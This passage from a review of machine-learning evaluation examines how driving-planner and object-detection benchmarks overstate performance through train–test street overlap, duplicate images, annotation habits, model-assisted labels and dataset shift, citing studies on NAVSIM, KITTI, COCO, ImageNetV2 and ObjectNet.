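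Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data showed driving more or less straight ahead, where continuing as before usually works. They also gave blank images to VAD, another camera-based planner. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they measured how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road, the rate was 2.93% for Ego-MLP and 1.59% for UniAD, which showed an advantage from cameras that the older measures had missed.

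Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, designed a benchmark to close this loophole. It uses recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner receives sensor data, the vehicle's status and a command (left, straight or right), and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along that path on a map seen from above, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score (PDMS):

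PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. The remaining terms measure progress along the route, time to collision (whether the car keeps a safe margin) and comfort. A safe and comfortable path with 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 91.7 out of 100. The same path scores 0 if it leaves the road.

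Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which a car that kept its speed and direction scored more than 80. This filter and a second one reduced that strategy's average score from 79 to 22, while human drivers scored 95 on the remaining scenes. Vehicle status alone was no longer enough for a top score. But the filters did not separate the training streets from the test streets.

### The same planners on known and unknown streets

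In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (November 2026), Poh, Rösch and Stiller reported that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split that reduces this to 0.2% and keeps all four cities in every part. They trained four planners on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP, which has no sensors and cannot recognize a place, served as a control.

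They scored each version of each planner on the test set of its own split, as a benchmark normally would, and then scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split might have seen the streets in those scenes in training data from other drives, but the version trained on the new split had not.

| Planner | Change in PDMS, each version on its own test set | Change in PDMS, both versions on the same scenes |
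|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | +2.3 | −1.5 |

Scoring each version on its own test set hides most of the effect because the new test set is easier for these planners. Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher there, although remembered streets cannot have affected its score. About two thirds of the new test scenes come from drives in NAVSIM's original training data, and the mix of cities differs. For Latent TransFuser, the easier scenes almost exactly offset the loss of familiar streets.

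Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points on identical scenes roughly indicates how much the change of training data matters apart from place. For the other planners, Poh and colleagues checked whether the loss occurred where memory could have helped, by separating the 7,941 scenes according to whether an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points in scenes where a drive had passed and by 0.7 points where none had. DrivoR's differed by 4.0 and 0.3 points. Beyond 5 metres from the nearest training drive, the differences were consistent with zero. If the original training set had produced better planners overall, they should have been better on unfamiliar streets too.

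Most of the loss came from scenes that scored zero. For DiffusionDrive, the share of these scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, often because the car left the road. The score exaggerates some of these differences. For example, on a narrow street in Pittsburgh, the planners trained on the new split steered a few decimetres too far to the left and scored zero, while the others scored 98.

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw maps, which provide more direct evidence of memorization. About 65% of the mapped area is hidden, meaning it lies outside the camera images or behind something else. Poh and colleagues scored the maps by dividing the area shared by predicted and labelled road by their combined area. With the original training set, DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 on hidden road and 0.66 on visible road. With the new training set, it scored 0.48 and 0.54. Both planners use only the current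 frame, so they could not have used earlier frames to map the hidden road. The loss in driving score also persisted when Poh and colleagues trained the planners without the mapping task, so the memorization does not depend on learning to draw maps.

Someone building a taxi service for four cities might not mind if the planner has memorized their streets. The original score would then be the relevant one, because the test would match the intended use. But a memorized street can be out of date or wrong. In one of Poh and colleagues' examples, the map labels omitted part of the drivable area. Planners trained on the original split omitted it too, while those trained on the new split drew it. A company that wants its cars to use knowledge of the streets can give them an explicit map, which people can inspect and update.

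On nuScenes, Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive, a planner that also detects objects. With Lilja and colleagues' split, its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and its detection score fell from 41.8 to 32.8. The drop in detection suggests that keeping training and test streets separate can matter for moving objects too. But the test scenes changed with the split, so the figures don't show how much of the decline in performance came from unfamiliar places and how much from harder scenes.

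### A planner that cannot see the traffic

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, asked how much of a score depends on seeing the current traffic. They started from DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Driving on Registers*. DrivoR compresses its camera images into numerical summaries that its planning module works from. Löwens and colleagues stored these summaries for every NAVSIM training frame, along with the car's position and direction.

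During the test, the planner received no current images. It received summaries from up to ten other drives within 20 metres, together with the vehicle's current status and the command. Most of these drives took place several weeks before or after the test scene, so the summaries could reveal a bend, a crossing or a street that is usually crowded, but not a cyclist who was there during the test scene.

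Löwens and colleagues ran the same comparison on several other benchmarks. NAVSIM v2 adds artificially rendered views and uses an extended score. HUGSIM and RealEngine are simulators built from recorded drives. Bench2Drive uses a graphics engine to produce new images after every planning step. It has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situation, and its driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations, as *DriveDPO* (2025) describes.

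| Benchmark | With cameras | With memories | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, continuous driving | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM v1, a planner that could not see current traffic scored 2.6 points lower than the same planner with cameras. In the 694 scenes with cyclists, the difference was only 0.9 points. On Bench2Drive routes that involve pedestrians and cyclists, the difference was 36.3 points.

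Löwens and colleagues offer several reasons for NAVSIM's tolerance. The memory planner drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was usually dense, and a slower car meets fewer obstacles over four seconds. The planner lost points mainly for making less progress. It also received clues from the human driver. In most of the scenes they examined where the planner stopped for a red light or a crosswalk, the human driver had already seen the reason to stop and was braking at the start. The planner received this braking as part of the vehicle's status. Bench2Drive routes don't provide this clue because they start from a standstill.

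HUGSIM shows that longer tests are not enough. Its drives lasted up to 56 seconds for the memory planner, but the scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, and the memory planner did nearly as well as the one with cameras. When RealEngine added road users who were not in the recording, the memory planner did much worse than the one with cameras, and worse even than the one with neither cameras nor memories.

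These results mean that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a planner reacts to other road users, because a planner that cannot react to them gets nearly the same score. They do not show that DrivoR ignores its cameras. The NAVSIM v1 test set is also largely saturated, with the best methods scoring above 90, according to *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026).

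### The dispute over Pittsburgh

The memory planner explicitly looks up earlier drives. An ordinary planner could do something similar without a lookup if its network had memorized the streets during training. Löwens and colleagues tested this by removing all Pittsburgh recordings from the training data of the camera-based DrivoR and scoring it on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM v2. The score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. On Bench2Drive, removing two simulated towns barely changed the score, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that remembered geography is unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

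Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other planners on NAVSIM v1. DiffusionDrive's score fell from 85.8 to 75.0 on Pittsburgh scenes, and Latent TransFuser's fell from 79.4 to 68.8. Both lost less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP, which has no sensor input, lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the drop came from losing examples of how people drive there. Only the planners that use sensors lost the remaining seven or so points.

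The two teams tested different planners, but this alone does not settle the question. DrivoR also did worse on unfamiliar streets in Poh and colleagues' main experiment, and in Pittsburgh its loss was 7.7 points larger where a training drive had passed than where none had. Poh and colleagues did not train DrivoR without Pittsburgh data.

The scenes and the scoring also differ. NAVSIM v1 uses only recorded images. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes NAVSIM v2, which has two stages. The planner starts from a recorded image in the first stage and from several artificial views in the second. These views show the scene four seconds later, from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path. The views closest to where the planner's first-stage path ended count most. The final score for a scene is the product of the two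 stage scores.

Because the combined score is the product of the two stage scores, it can rise even when a planner loses a useful memory. Suppose a planner trained with Pittsburgh scores 0.70 on the recorded images in stage one and 0.56 on the artificial images in stage two, for a product of 0.39. Without Pittsburgh, it might score 0.60 and 0.71, for a product of 0.43. This could happen if remembering a street helps the planner when the car is on its usual path but misleads it when the car has drifted off. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They trained six planners to suppress image features of sky, vegetation and buildings, and all six improved on NAVSIM v2, mostly through better results in stage two. They did not test whether the planners had used those features to recognize places.

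When Poh and colleagues scored their two planners on stage one alone, the loss in Pittsburgh was even larger, at 19.4 points for DiffusionDrive and 15.9 for Latent TransFuser. Other vehicles in their test repeated their recorded movements, whereas in the full benchmark those vehicles react to the tested car. The training sets may also differ, since Löwens and colleagues report that about 80% of the training data remained after they removed Pittsburgh, while Poh and colleagues' figures give 91%. Latent TransFuser's loss on NAVSIM v1 also ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points depending on the random seeds used in training, so a rise of 3.7 points between two trained models is not strong evidence that removing Pittsburgh helps.

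To settle most of this question, researchers could train DrivoR with and without Pittsburgh, using several random seeds, then score both versions on the same Pittsburgh scenes and report the two stages separately. The artificial views for these scenes already exist. If leaving out Pittsburgh lowered only the stage-one score, that would show that DrivoR's memory helps near the recorded path and that the product of the two stage scores had hidden this. No drop in either stage would point to a difference between planners, which researchers could test by running Latent TransFuser through stage two. A drop in both would contradict Löwens and colleagues' result.

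For recorded scenes, the evidence already favours Poh and colleagues. The effect they report appears in three planners, depends on the distance to a training drive, and comes with maps of roads that the cameras could not see. But the effect is moderate. DrivoR still scores 89.7 on streets absent from its training data, so Löwens and colleagues could be right that memory is not the main reason for its high score.

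### Duplicate images and copied mistakes

Training and test sets can share whole images as well as streets. The AICrowd Mapping Challenge is a dataset of satellite images in which models outline buildings. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou, 2023) reports that about 93% of its validation images and about 93% of its test images also occur in the training set.

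Adimoolam and colleagues searched for copies with a perceptual hash, a short code that depends on an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. The program shrinks the image, keeps its 64 broadest patterns of variation, and records whether each is above or below their average. Two images with the same 64-bit code count as duplicates. They also computed codes for rotated and mirrored versions of the images to find copies altered in those ways. On 10,000 images with known duplicates, the method missed two and raised no false alarms. It found almost no real duplication in two other datasets of buildings seen from above.

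HiSup, a method for outlining buildings, had an average precision of 79.4 on the AICrowd test set. It scored 79.7 on test images that had a copy in the training set and 65.4 on the rest. The lower score barely affected the overall figure because only about 7% of the test images had no such copy.

Some validation images had wrong or incomplete outlines, and both HiSup and another method, PolyWorld, reproduced the mistakes. Random labelling errors like these normally lower a model's score, but if duplication puts the same image and faulty outline in the training set, the model can learn the error and score higher by repeating it.

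Removing duplicate images is simple but eliminates most of the data. Adimoolam and colleagues removed duplicates within each split, then removed training images that also occurred in the validation set, which left 15,392 of 280,741 training images.

### What a better split leaves in place

Duplicate images and shared streets are forms of data leakage because they give the model information about particular test examples during training. Leakage breaks the assumption that test examples are independent of training examples, and a better split can at least approximately restore that independence. The circularity in labels and categories is different because it does not depend on how the recordings are split.

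Splitting the recordings by street, city or date uses only the information in the dataset. As in the example of two worlds with identical datasets, the scores are the same whether leaving wheelchair users unmarked is correct or a mistake, so we cannot tell from any split which it is.

NAVSIM has several such dependencies. Its simulation places other road users where the dataset has boxes for them. If annotators missed someone, the planner can drive through that person's position without registering a collision, whether or not the street appeared in the training data. DrivoR's training adds to the problem because the network learns to predict several components of the score, such as collisions and staying on the road. It therefore learns to avoid what the labels count as a collision, and the test uses the same definition.

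Scene selection can remove evidence of labelling errors. Dauner and colleagues discarded scenes in which the human driver scored less than 80, partly to get rid of inaccurate boxes. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because a planner should not lose points for labelling errors, but a low score for a competent driver is also a sign that the labels or scoring rules may be wrong. Poh and colleagues' split uses the remaining scenes, so the same filter applies to it. NAVSIM v2 takes a milder approach and ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, for instance by briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

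The clues from the human driver also remain after a new split. If the car is already braking when the test begins, the planner gets the same hint, even on a street it has never seen. The memory planner would have almost nothing to look up on a clean split, but a planner with cameras could still read the road layout from the images, take the hint from the brakes and score well without reacting to anyone. Löwens and colleagues note that separating the streets controls for remembered places but does not make a response to traffic necessary on the benchmark. Different scenarios are needed to test that response, along with new labels to find people whom the annotators left out.

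## Experiments with new labels and newly collected images

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the labelling policy by having other people label the same images. They can also collect new images for the same task, which changes the places, the cameras and the collectors' choices at once.

### Labelling the same images again

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four public datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, mostly from Germany, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs.

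First, annotators searched each image for one class at a time, such as cars, and put a point on every example that nobody had marked yet. Three people did this for each image and class, and they were told to mark doubtful cases too. Next, two people drew or corrected a tight box around each marked object. Finally, at least 11 people chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". Their votes gave each object a probability for every class, so an object that nine of 11 people labeled "pedestrian" had a probability of about 82% for that class. Ambiguous objects received more votes, and experts removed duplicate boxes. The team paid for 5,000 hours of annotation.

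The number of labelled objects rose by 60% on KITTI (from 39,597 to 63,348) and by 40% on COCO, but only by 8.6% on Pascal VOC and 5.1% on Cityscapes. Three experts then checked 600 random KITTI images for missing labels. They found that 41.5% of visible objects had no label in the old set, compared with 11.6% in the new one.

The team could follow official annotation guidelines for Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. They found no explicit policy for KITTI or COCO, so they wrote their own after inspecting the existing annotations. The old KITTI policy is therefore known mainly through the labels it produced, and the new policy is partly based on those labels.

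### The scores under old and new labels

Penquitt and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. They had trained three (RT-DETR-L, YOLOv8-L and Faster R-CNN) on the dataset's old labels. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a user names in words, and nobody had fitted them to KITTI. The table gives average precision, averaged over ten thresholds for the required overlap between reported and labelled boxes. The new-label scores count only objects whose class had a probability of at least 80%.

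| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | COCO, old | COCO, new | Cityscapes, old | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 52.4 | 47.2 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 47.1 | 43.1 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO (open vocabulary) | 29.2 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLO-World (open vocabulary) | 19.9 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
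| OWL-ViT (open vocabulary) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

On KITTI, the three fitted detectors lost between 39 and 51 points, while Grounding DINO gained ten and moved from fourth place to first. Both columns use the same detector outputs and differ only in the labels.

Circularity predicts this pattern. A detector trained on a set of labels learns what cars look like, but also the annotators' habits, such as how small an object can be before they stop marking it, how they draw the box when part of a car is hidden, and how they distinguish a car from a van. These habits raise its score when the same annotators labelled the test set and lower it when other people did. A detector trained on other data never had this advantage, so its score should drop less when other people label the test set.

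When the team retrained RT-DETR-L on the new KITTI labels, its score rose by 34.1 points on the new labels and fell by 44.0 on the old ones. This further suggests that the new labels are a different test and not just a harder version of the old one, because training on a harder version should not lower the score on the easier one so much.

Missing labels cannot be the whole explanation. On objects that appear large in the image, which annotators rarely overlook, RT-DETR-L fell from 80.2 to 44.4 and Grounding DINO rose from 36.2 to 67.5. Differences in how people drew boxes and separated classes probably explain much of this. The score also weights KITTI's seven classes equally, so sitting people, whose labels rose from 40 to 229 in the 1,497 validation images, count as much as the thousands of cars.

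Grounding DINO's rise does not prove that the new labels are closer to the intended behavior. The new annotators drew tight boxes and answered plain questions such as "is the object in the box a car?" Open-vocabulary detectors learn from large general collections in which people use ordinary words in much the same way, so they may label objects much as the new annotators did. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that an independent comparison of the retrained detectors would need a third set of labels or a different task.

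### Which images the fitted detectors had seen

KITTI's organizers keep the labels of the official test images secret, so Penquitt and colleagues divided the 7,481 public images into 5,984 for training and 1,497 for validation. They don't say outright that the KITTI scores come only from the 1,497. If the scores also cover training images, the trained detectors could have memorized some of the old labels, which would exaggerate the fall from 78.5.

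Even a clean division may have left some overlap. An earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), used parts of exactly the same size and described the division as random. KITTI's images come from continuous drives, so a random division can put similar views of the same street in both parts, as happened with the mapping data in nuScenes. Neither possibility explains why Grounding DINO improved.

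### How many of the missing objects are mistakes

KITTI's original annotators marked some regions as "don't care" because they contained objects that had not been labelled individually. The new annotators labelled those objects. Of the 22,710 objects missing from the old labels, only 6,650 lie outside these regions. 961 of the missing objects are at least 40 pixels high and have a class probability of at least 80%, which is equivalent to 2.4% of the original number of labels. Of those 961, 397 lie outside the "don't care" regions, equivalent to 1% of the original number.

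So most of the 60% increase comes from small objects and from a known decision to leave parts of the images unlabelled. Whether that decision was acceptable depends on what the data is used for. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at a distance of about 31 metres. The strict count leaves out nearly every pedestrian beyond that distance. This may be reasonable for a car in a slow residential street, but a car at 80 km/h needs more than 31 metres to stop.

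In the 2025 study, the 1,497 images had 896 pedestrian labels, and the new annotation revealed between 42 and 683 unlabeled pedestrians, depending on the criteria. The lowest figure counts only people who were at least 40 pixels high, were outside the "don't care" regions, and had a probability of at least 80%. With a minimum height of 25 pixels and a probability of at least 50%, 228 pedestrians had no label and another 156 had badly placed boxes.

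Part of COCO's increase comes from a difference in labelling method rather than from errors in the original labels. COCO's annotators could draw one region around a crowd of similar objects, whereas the new annotators labelled each object separately. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, and the number of books from 1,161 to 3,218. Other classes shrank, with televisions falling from 288 to 172. Under the strict criteria, the missing objects amount to 7.3% of COCO's original labels.

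On Cityscapes, all six scores rose, including those of the fitted detectors. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the scores rose because the new labels include objects the old ones lacked and leave out objects the annotators could not agree on. Labeled bicycles in the validation images increased by 59%, but labeled cars fell by 13%, and removing doubtful cars makes a test easier. The fitted detectors gained 5.2 points on average and the open-vocabulary ones 6.0, so there is little sign that the fitted detectors had relied on the old annotators' habits. This makes sense if both groups of annotators followed the same written guidelines. The KITTI result shows that the effect can be large when the guidelines differ.

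Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) found similar results in an earlier relabelling of COCO, *Benchmarking a Benchmark*. They trained and scored a model on both the original labels and a new set, and concluded that annotation style matters enough for developers to choose it to suit the task.

### Searching for label errors with a detector

Relabelling everything is expensive, so developers often use a detector to search for labelling mistakes. A program lists the detections that match no label, and people review them. But a detector trained on the same labels may have learned to miss the objects that those labels omit.

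Penquitt and colleagues compared how well two detectors found label errors, keeping every report with a confidence of at least 1%. On KITTI, unmatched reports from Grounding DINO covered 99.99% of the known label errors, while those from Cascade R-CNN, which the team had trained on KITTI's labels, covered 62%. Grounding DINO also produced about eight times as many unmatched reports, so it had far more chances to hit an error. Ranking the reports by confidence gives a fairer comparison, with an average precision of 59.7 for Grounding DINO and 20.3 for Cascade R-CNN. On Cityscapes, the two were nearly equal, at 23.4 and 23.7. Independence from the labels thus seems to have helped most on KITTI, where the fitted detectors' scores had fallen sharply.

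*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), from Mercedes-Benz, added a second check. A detector flags disagreements with the labels, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks each one. The system found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI. The relabelling revealed far more, partly because *AutoVDC* excluded "don't care" regions and heavily obscured objects. The method also cannot find an object that both the detector and the labels miss, because there is no disagreement to flag.

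### Box errors that repeat

Some label errors follow a rule that a detector can learn. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres in that time. Datasets give each box a single reference time, but annotators fit the box to laser points that the sensor may have recorded before or after that time.

Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, estimated where the boxes should have been. They modelled each vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate, moved its laser points to the reference time, and refitted the box. In ten recordings from each of three datasets, the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors grew with speed and lay mostly along the direction of travel. Boxes tended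 to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. The Argoverse 2 recordings were the ten with the fastest traffic, so their errors are probably larger than those in the dataset as a whole.

To test whether errors of this size matter, Justo Miro and colleagues randomly shifted the boxes in Argoverse 2's validation data. The average precision of the detector VoxelNeXt fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop about twice its 2.3-point lead over the previous best method. This shows that the benchmark is sensitive to box position, but it doesn't measure the effect of the real errors. A detector can't predict random shifts, so they lower its score, but it could learn to place cars consistently too far forward and lose no points on test boxes with the same error. Measuring the effect of the real errors would require correcting complete datasets and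 retraining detectors on them, which Justo Miro and colleagues leave for future work.

Checking labels against a physical reference avoids this circularity. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) presents a method that uses aerial views to label lidar data automatically. It scores the labels against human annotations and against 447 usable frames of a vehicle whose size and position were known precisely. An annotator's misplaced box cannot affect the second score, but a test on one vehicle provides little evidence about accuracy on pedestrians or trucks.

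### Labels made by another model

When a large model labels recordings automatically, a detector trained on those labels can reproduce the model's errors. The same errors can also enter the test labels if the model labels the test images or if people only review its suggestions.

*RefineAny3D* (2026) measures part of the effect on training. Some automatic labelling systems estimate distance from a single camera image, and systematic errors in that estimate shift the three-dimensional boxes. The researchers labelled KITTI images with one such system, LabelAny3D, and corrected the boxes with their own method. They then trained the same kind of detector on each set of boxes. Correction raised average precision by 2.19 points on easy objects, 2.37 on moderate ones and 0.72 on hard ones. The improvement was visible because they scored the detectors against KITTI's original labels, which LabelAny3D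 had not produced. If they had used the uncorrected LabelAny3D boxes for scoring, the detector trained on corrected boxes might have looked worse.

The clearest measurement of the effect on tests comes from a study of text labeling. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from recorded community conversations, many of them about vaccination. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from a language model. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The researchers then treated these decisions as the correct answers and scored the language models against them using F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

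GPT-4 scored 0.47 against annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, but the annotators who saw suggestions had moved toward them. Unassisted annotators applied one theme, "basing decisions on data", to four excerpts, while those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. Reviewing suggestions did not save time.

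Deciding whether an excerpt expresses mistrust is more subjective than deciding whether a box contains a car, so the effect in perception may be smaller. Penquitt and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Their annotators saw a proposed class for each box, and 11 people labelled a sample of the objects again without a proposal. The proposal had raised the share of votes for the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7.0 in Pascal VOC, but had not raised it in KITTI. People apparently follow suggestions when they are unsure, for instance about whether something is a cup or a bowl. The experiment tested only how people classify marked objects, not whether they notice objects that a labelling model has failed to mark.

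Each of these studies measures one route. To measure both together, researchers could train one detector on model-made labels and another on independent human labels, then score each detector against both sets of labels. Penquitt and colleagues' retraining experiment on KITTI has this design, except that people made both sets of labels. In that experiment, the choice of training labels changed RT-DETR-L's score by 34 points in one direction or 44 in the other, depending on the test labels. Two labelling systems that differ less than KITTI's old and new policies would presumably produce a smaller effect.

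Using several models to select the data can reduce the bias. *ECCV Caption* (2022) describes a dataset for matching images with captions, in which models selected candidate pairs and people verified them. The paper measured how much a model's score changed when only some of the models, including the one being tested, helped select the pairs. The change became smaller as more models took part. Using several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

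Automatic labelling can also mark objects that human annotators missed. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) shows examples of this from Pascal VOC, along with others in which the automatic label gave an object the wrong class. Accepting less certain labels added more mistakes, but the detectors trained on them improved. A model that learned from other data is therefore a useful second annotator for a test set, as long as developers did not also use it to label the training set.

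### New photographs of the same kinds of objects

Collecting new images changes more than relabelling does. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested how much datasets differ by training a classifier to tell which of 12 popular datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. They also trained classifiers to recognize cars. Average precision was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

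Datasets have since grown enormously, but networks can still tell them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the first experiment with three very large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. As a control, they split a single collection into three at random, and the network could no longer tell which part new images came from. A network can therefore learn some consistent trace of how each collection was made, even though all three aim to cover the visual world broadly. These results don't show whether that trace affects recognition.

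*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on newly collected images. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and researchers had compared models on the same test images for years. Recht and colleagues made a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Like the original researchers, they took photographs from Flickr and asked crowdworkers which ones showed a given class. They then selected images so that the share of workers who recognized the class matched that of the old test set. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old ones.

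The selection rule had a large effect. When Recht and colleagues instead chose the images that workers recognized most consistently, models scored about two points higher than on the original test. Both versions of the new test set drew on the same candidate images and had the same classes.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to this step. Because only a few workers judged each image, the observed share who accepted it is a noisy estimate. If most candidates are hard to recognize, an image that seven out of ten workers accepted is more likely to be a hard image that was accepted that often by chance than an easy one. Matching the observed shares therefore produced a harder test set. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.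 So when collectors kept the source and the procedure almost unchanged, the old test overstated accuracy by only a few points.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) changed much more in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and specified the room, the camera angle and how to turn the object, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. This removed habits that photographers share, such as showing a chair upright and from the front. ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, and is for testing only. Models trained on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points on the shared classes. Part of the loss came from clutter, because many photographs show several objects. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction*, found that models did considerably better when given only the part of the image containing the object.

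### What broader training data changes

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on many distribution shifts. Most techniques meant to make models more robust did not help with newly collected images. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap.

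Later models learned from much broader data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web, and compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. CoCa, a later model from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), also learned from very large general collections. The figures here are for the version of CoCa that was not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

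| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet (shared classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% |
| CLIP | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.7% |

CLIP and ResNet-101 had the same score on ImageNet, but CLIP recognized more than twice as many objects in ObjectNet. This is strong evidence that the gap between scores on an old and a new test depends on the model as well as the test, and that varied training data can close much of it. The improvement on ImageNetV2 looks smaller when measured in errors. ResNet-101 made 50% more errors on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and CoCa still made about 41% more.

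Similarly, Grounding DINO's results on street scenes suggest that broad training made it less dependent on the peculiarities of one dataset. Without fitting to KITTI, it beat all three fitted detectors on the new KITTI labels and came within a point of the best of them on Cityscapes. But its average precision was only 39.4 on KITTI and 43.8 on Cityscapes, so it was still not an accurate detector of everything in the street.

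### From one driving dataset to another

Driving datasets differ in sensors, countries and labelling rules, so testing a detector on a different dataset changes several things at once. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*, trained lidar-based car detectors on one of five datasets and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell sharply, mainly because the detectors had learned the usual size of cars in their training data, and American cars are larger on average than German ones. Correcting for the average size recovered much of the lost accuracy.

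*ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports results for one such move, from Waymo's American data to KITTI. A detector trained on Waymo had an average precision of 27.5 for cars on KITTI, compared with 73.5 for the same design trained on KITTI. Correcting for car size raised the 27.5 to 59.2. When the scoring ignored height and compared only the boxes' outlines from above, the uncorrected detector scored 67.6 and the one trained on KITTI scored 83.3. The uncorrected detector was therefore finding most of the cars but reporting boxes of the wrong shape. For emergency braking, that failure is much less serious than the gap between 27.5 and 73.5 makes it seem.

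Yang and colleagues also had the detector label KITTI's training images, then trained it on the more reliable labels. Combined with the size correction, this raised the score to 73.4, nearly the same as training on KITTI's human labels. The model-made labels clearly helped, and the evidence is good because the final test used human labels.

### When rankings hold

A test can overstate every model's score and still identify the best model. Models ranked in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Years of comparing models on the same test images had not led researchers to favor models that suited only those images. Penquitt and colleagues likewise describe rankings as largely stable under the new labels. On COCO and Pascal VOC, detectors changed places only with detectors ranked close to them.

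In both exceptions, the ranking held among models trained on the same data but not when it included a model trained on different data. ResNet-101 and CLIP tied on ImageNet but were 40 points apart on ObjectNet. Grounding DINO ranked fourth on KITTI with the old labels and first with the new ones, while the three detectors fitted to KITTI kept nearly the same order among themselves. This is the same reversal as in the earlier example, where the detector that found more unlabelled pedestrians got the lower score.

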